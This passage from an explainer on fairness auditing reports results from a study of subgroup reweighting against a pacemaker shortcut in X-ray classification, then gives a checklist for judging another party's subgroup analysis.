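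The next table shows accuracy for that attribute's two groups, averaged over two methods that give some subgroups more weight in training. It uses the X-ray version's labels.

| Subgroups used for the correction | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
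| Random subgroups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

The small drop from correcting by sex is within the variation between runs, so it is safer to say that this correction did not help. The gain from including the pacemaker is much larger. Splitting useful subgroups further made little difference. Both methods still did better than no correction when a minority of the labels were wrong.

Alloula and colleagues introduced the bias themselves, so they knew its cause, which an auditor rarely does. They also studied only misleading shortcuts, not other problems such as having too few examples of a group. Still, the experiment shows that the variable missing from an analysis may not be an identity. If a hiring tool selects fewer women because it penalises employment gaps, the analyst needs to examine those gaps, even though no list of protected traits includes them. After any correction, the analyst should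 still measure the result by sex, as Alloula and colleagues did, to see whether it helped women.

### A checklist for judging someone else's analysis

- Does a plan dated before the results give a reason for each axis included and each one left out?
- Which axes does the analysis name as untested for lack of data? If there are none, ask what the data failed to record.
- Do the categories suit the country and the people the system handles?
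- Does every merged group come with separate figures, or with a privacy reason for withholding them?
- Does each rate come with the number of people, an interval and the number whose traits are unknown?
- Did anyone search beyond the list? If so, over which axes, with what minimum size, and did the search weight gaps by size?
- Did the analyst confirm any subgroup found by searching on people who played no part in the search?
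- If the developer changed the system, what evidence identified the cause, and did the gap shrink for the people originally affected?
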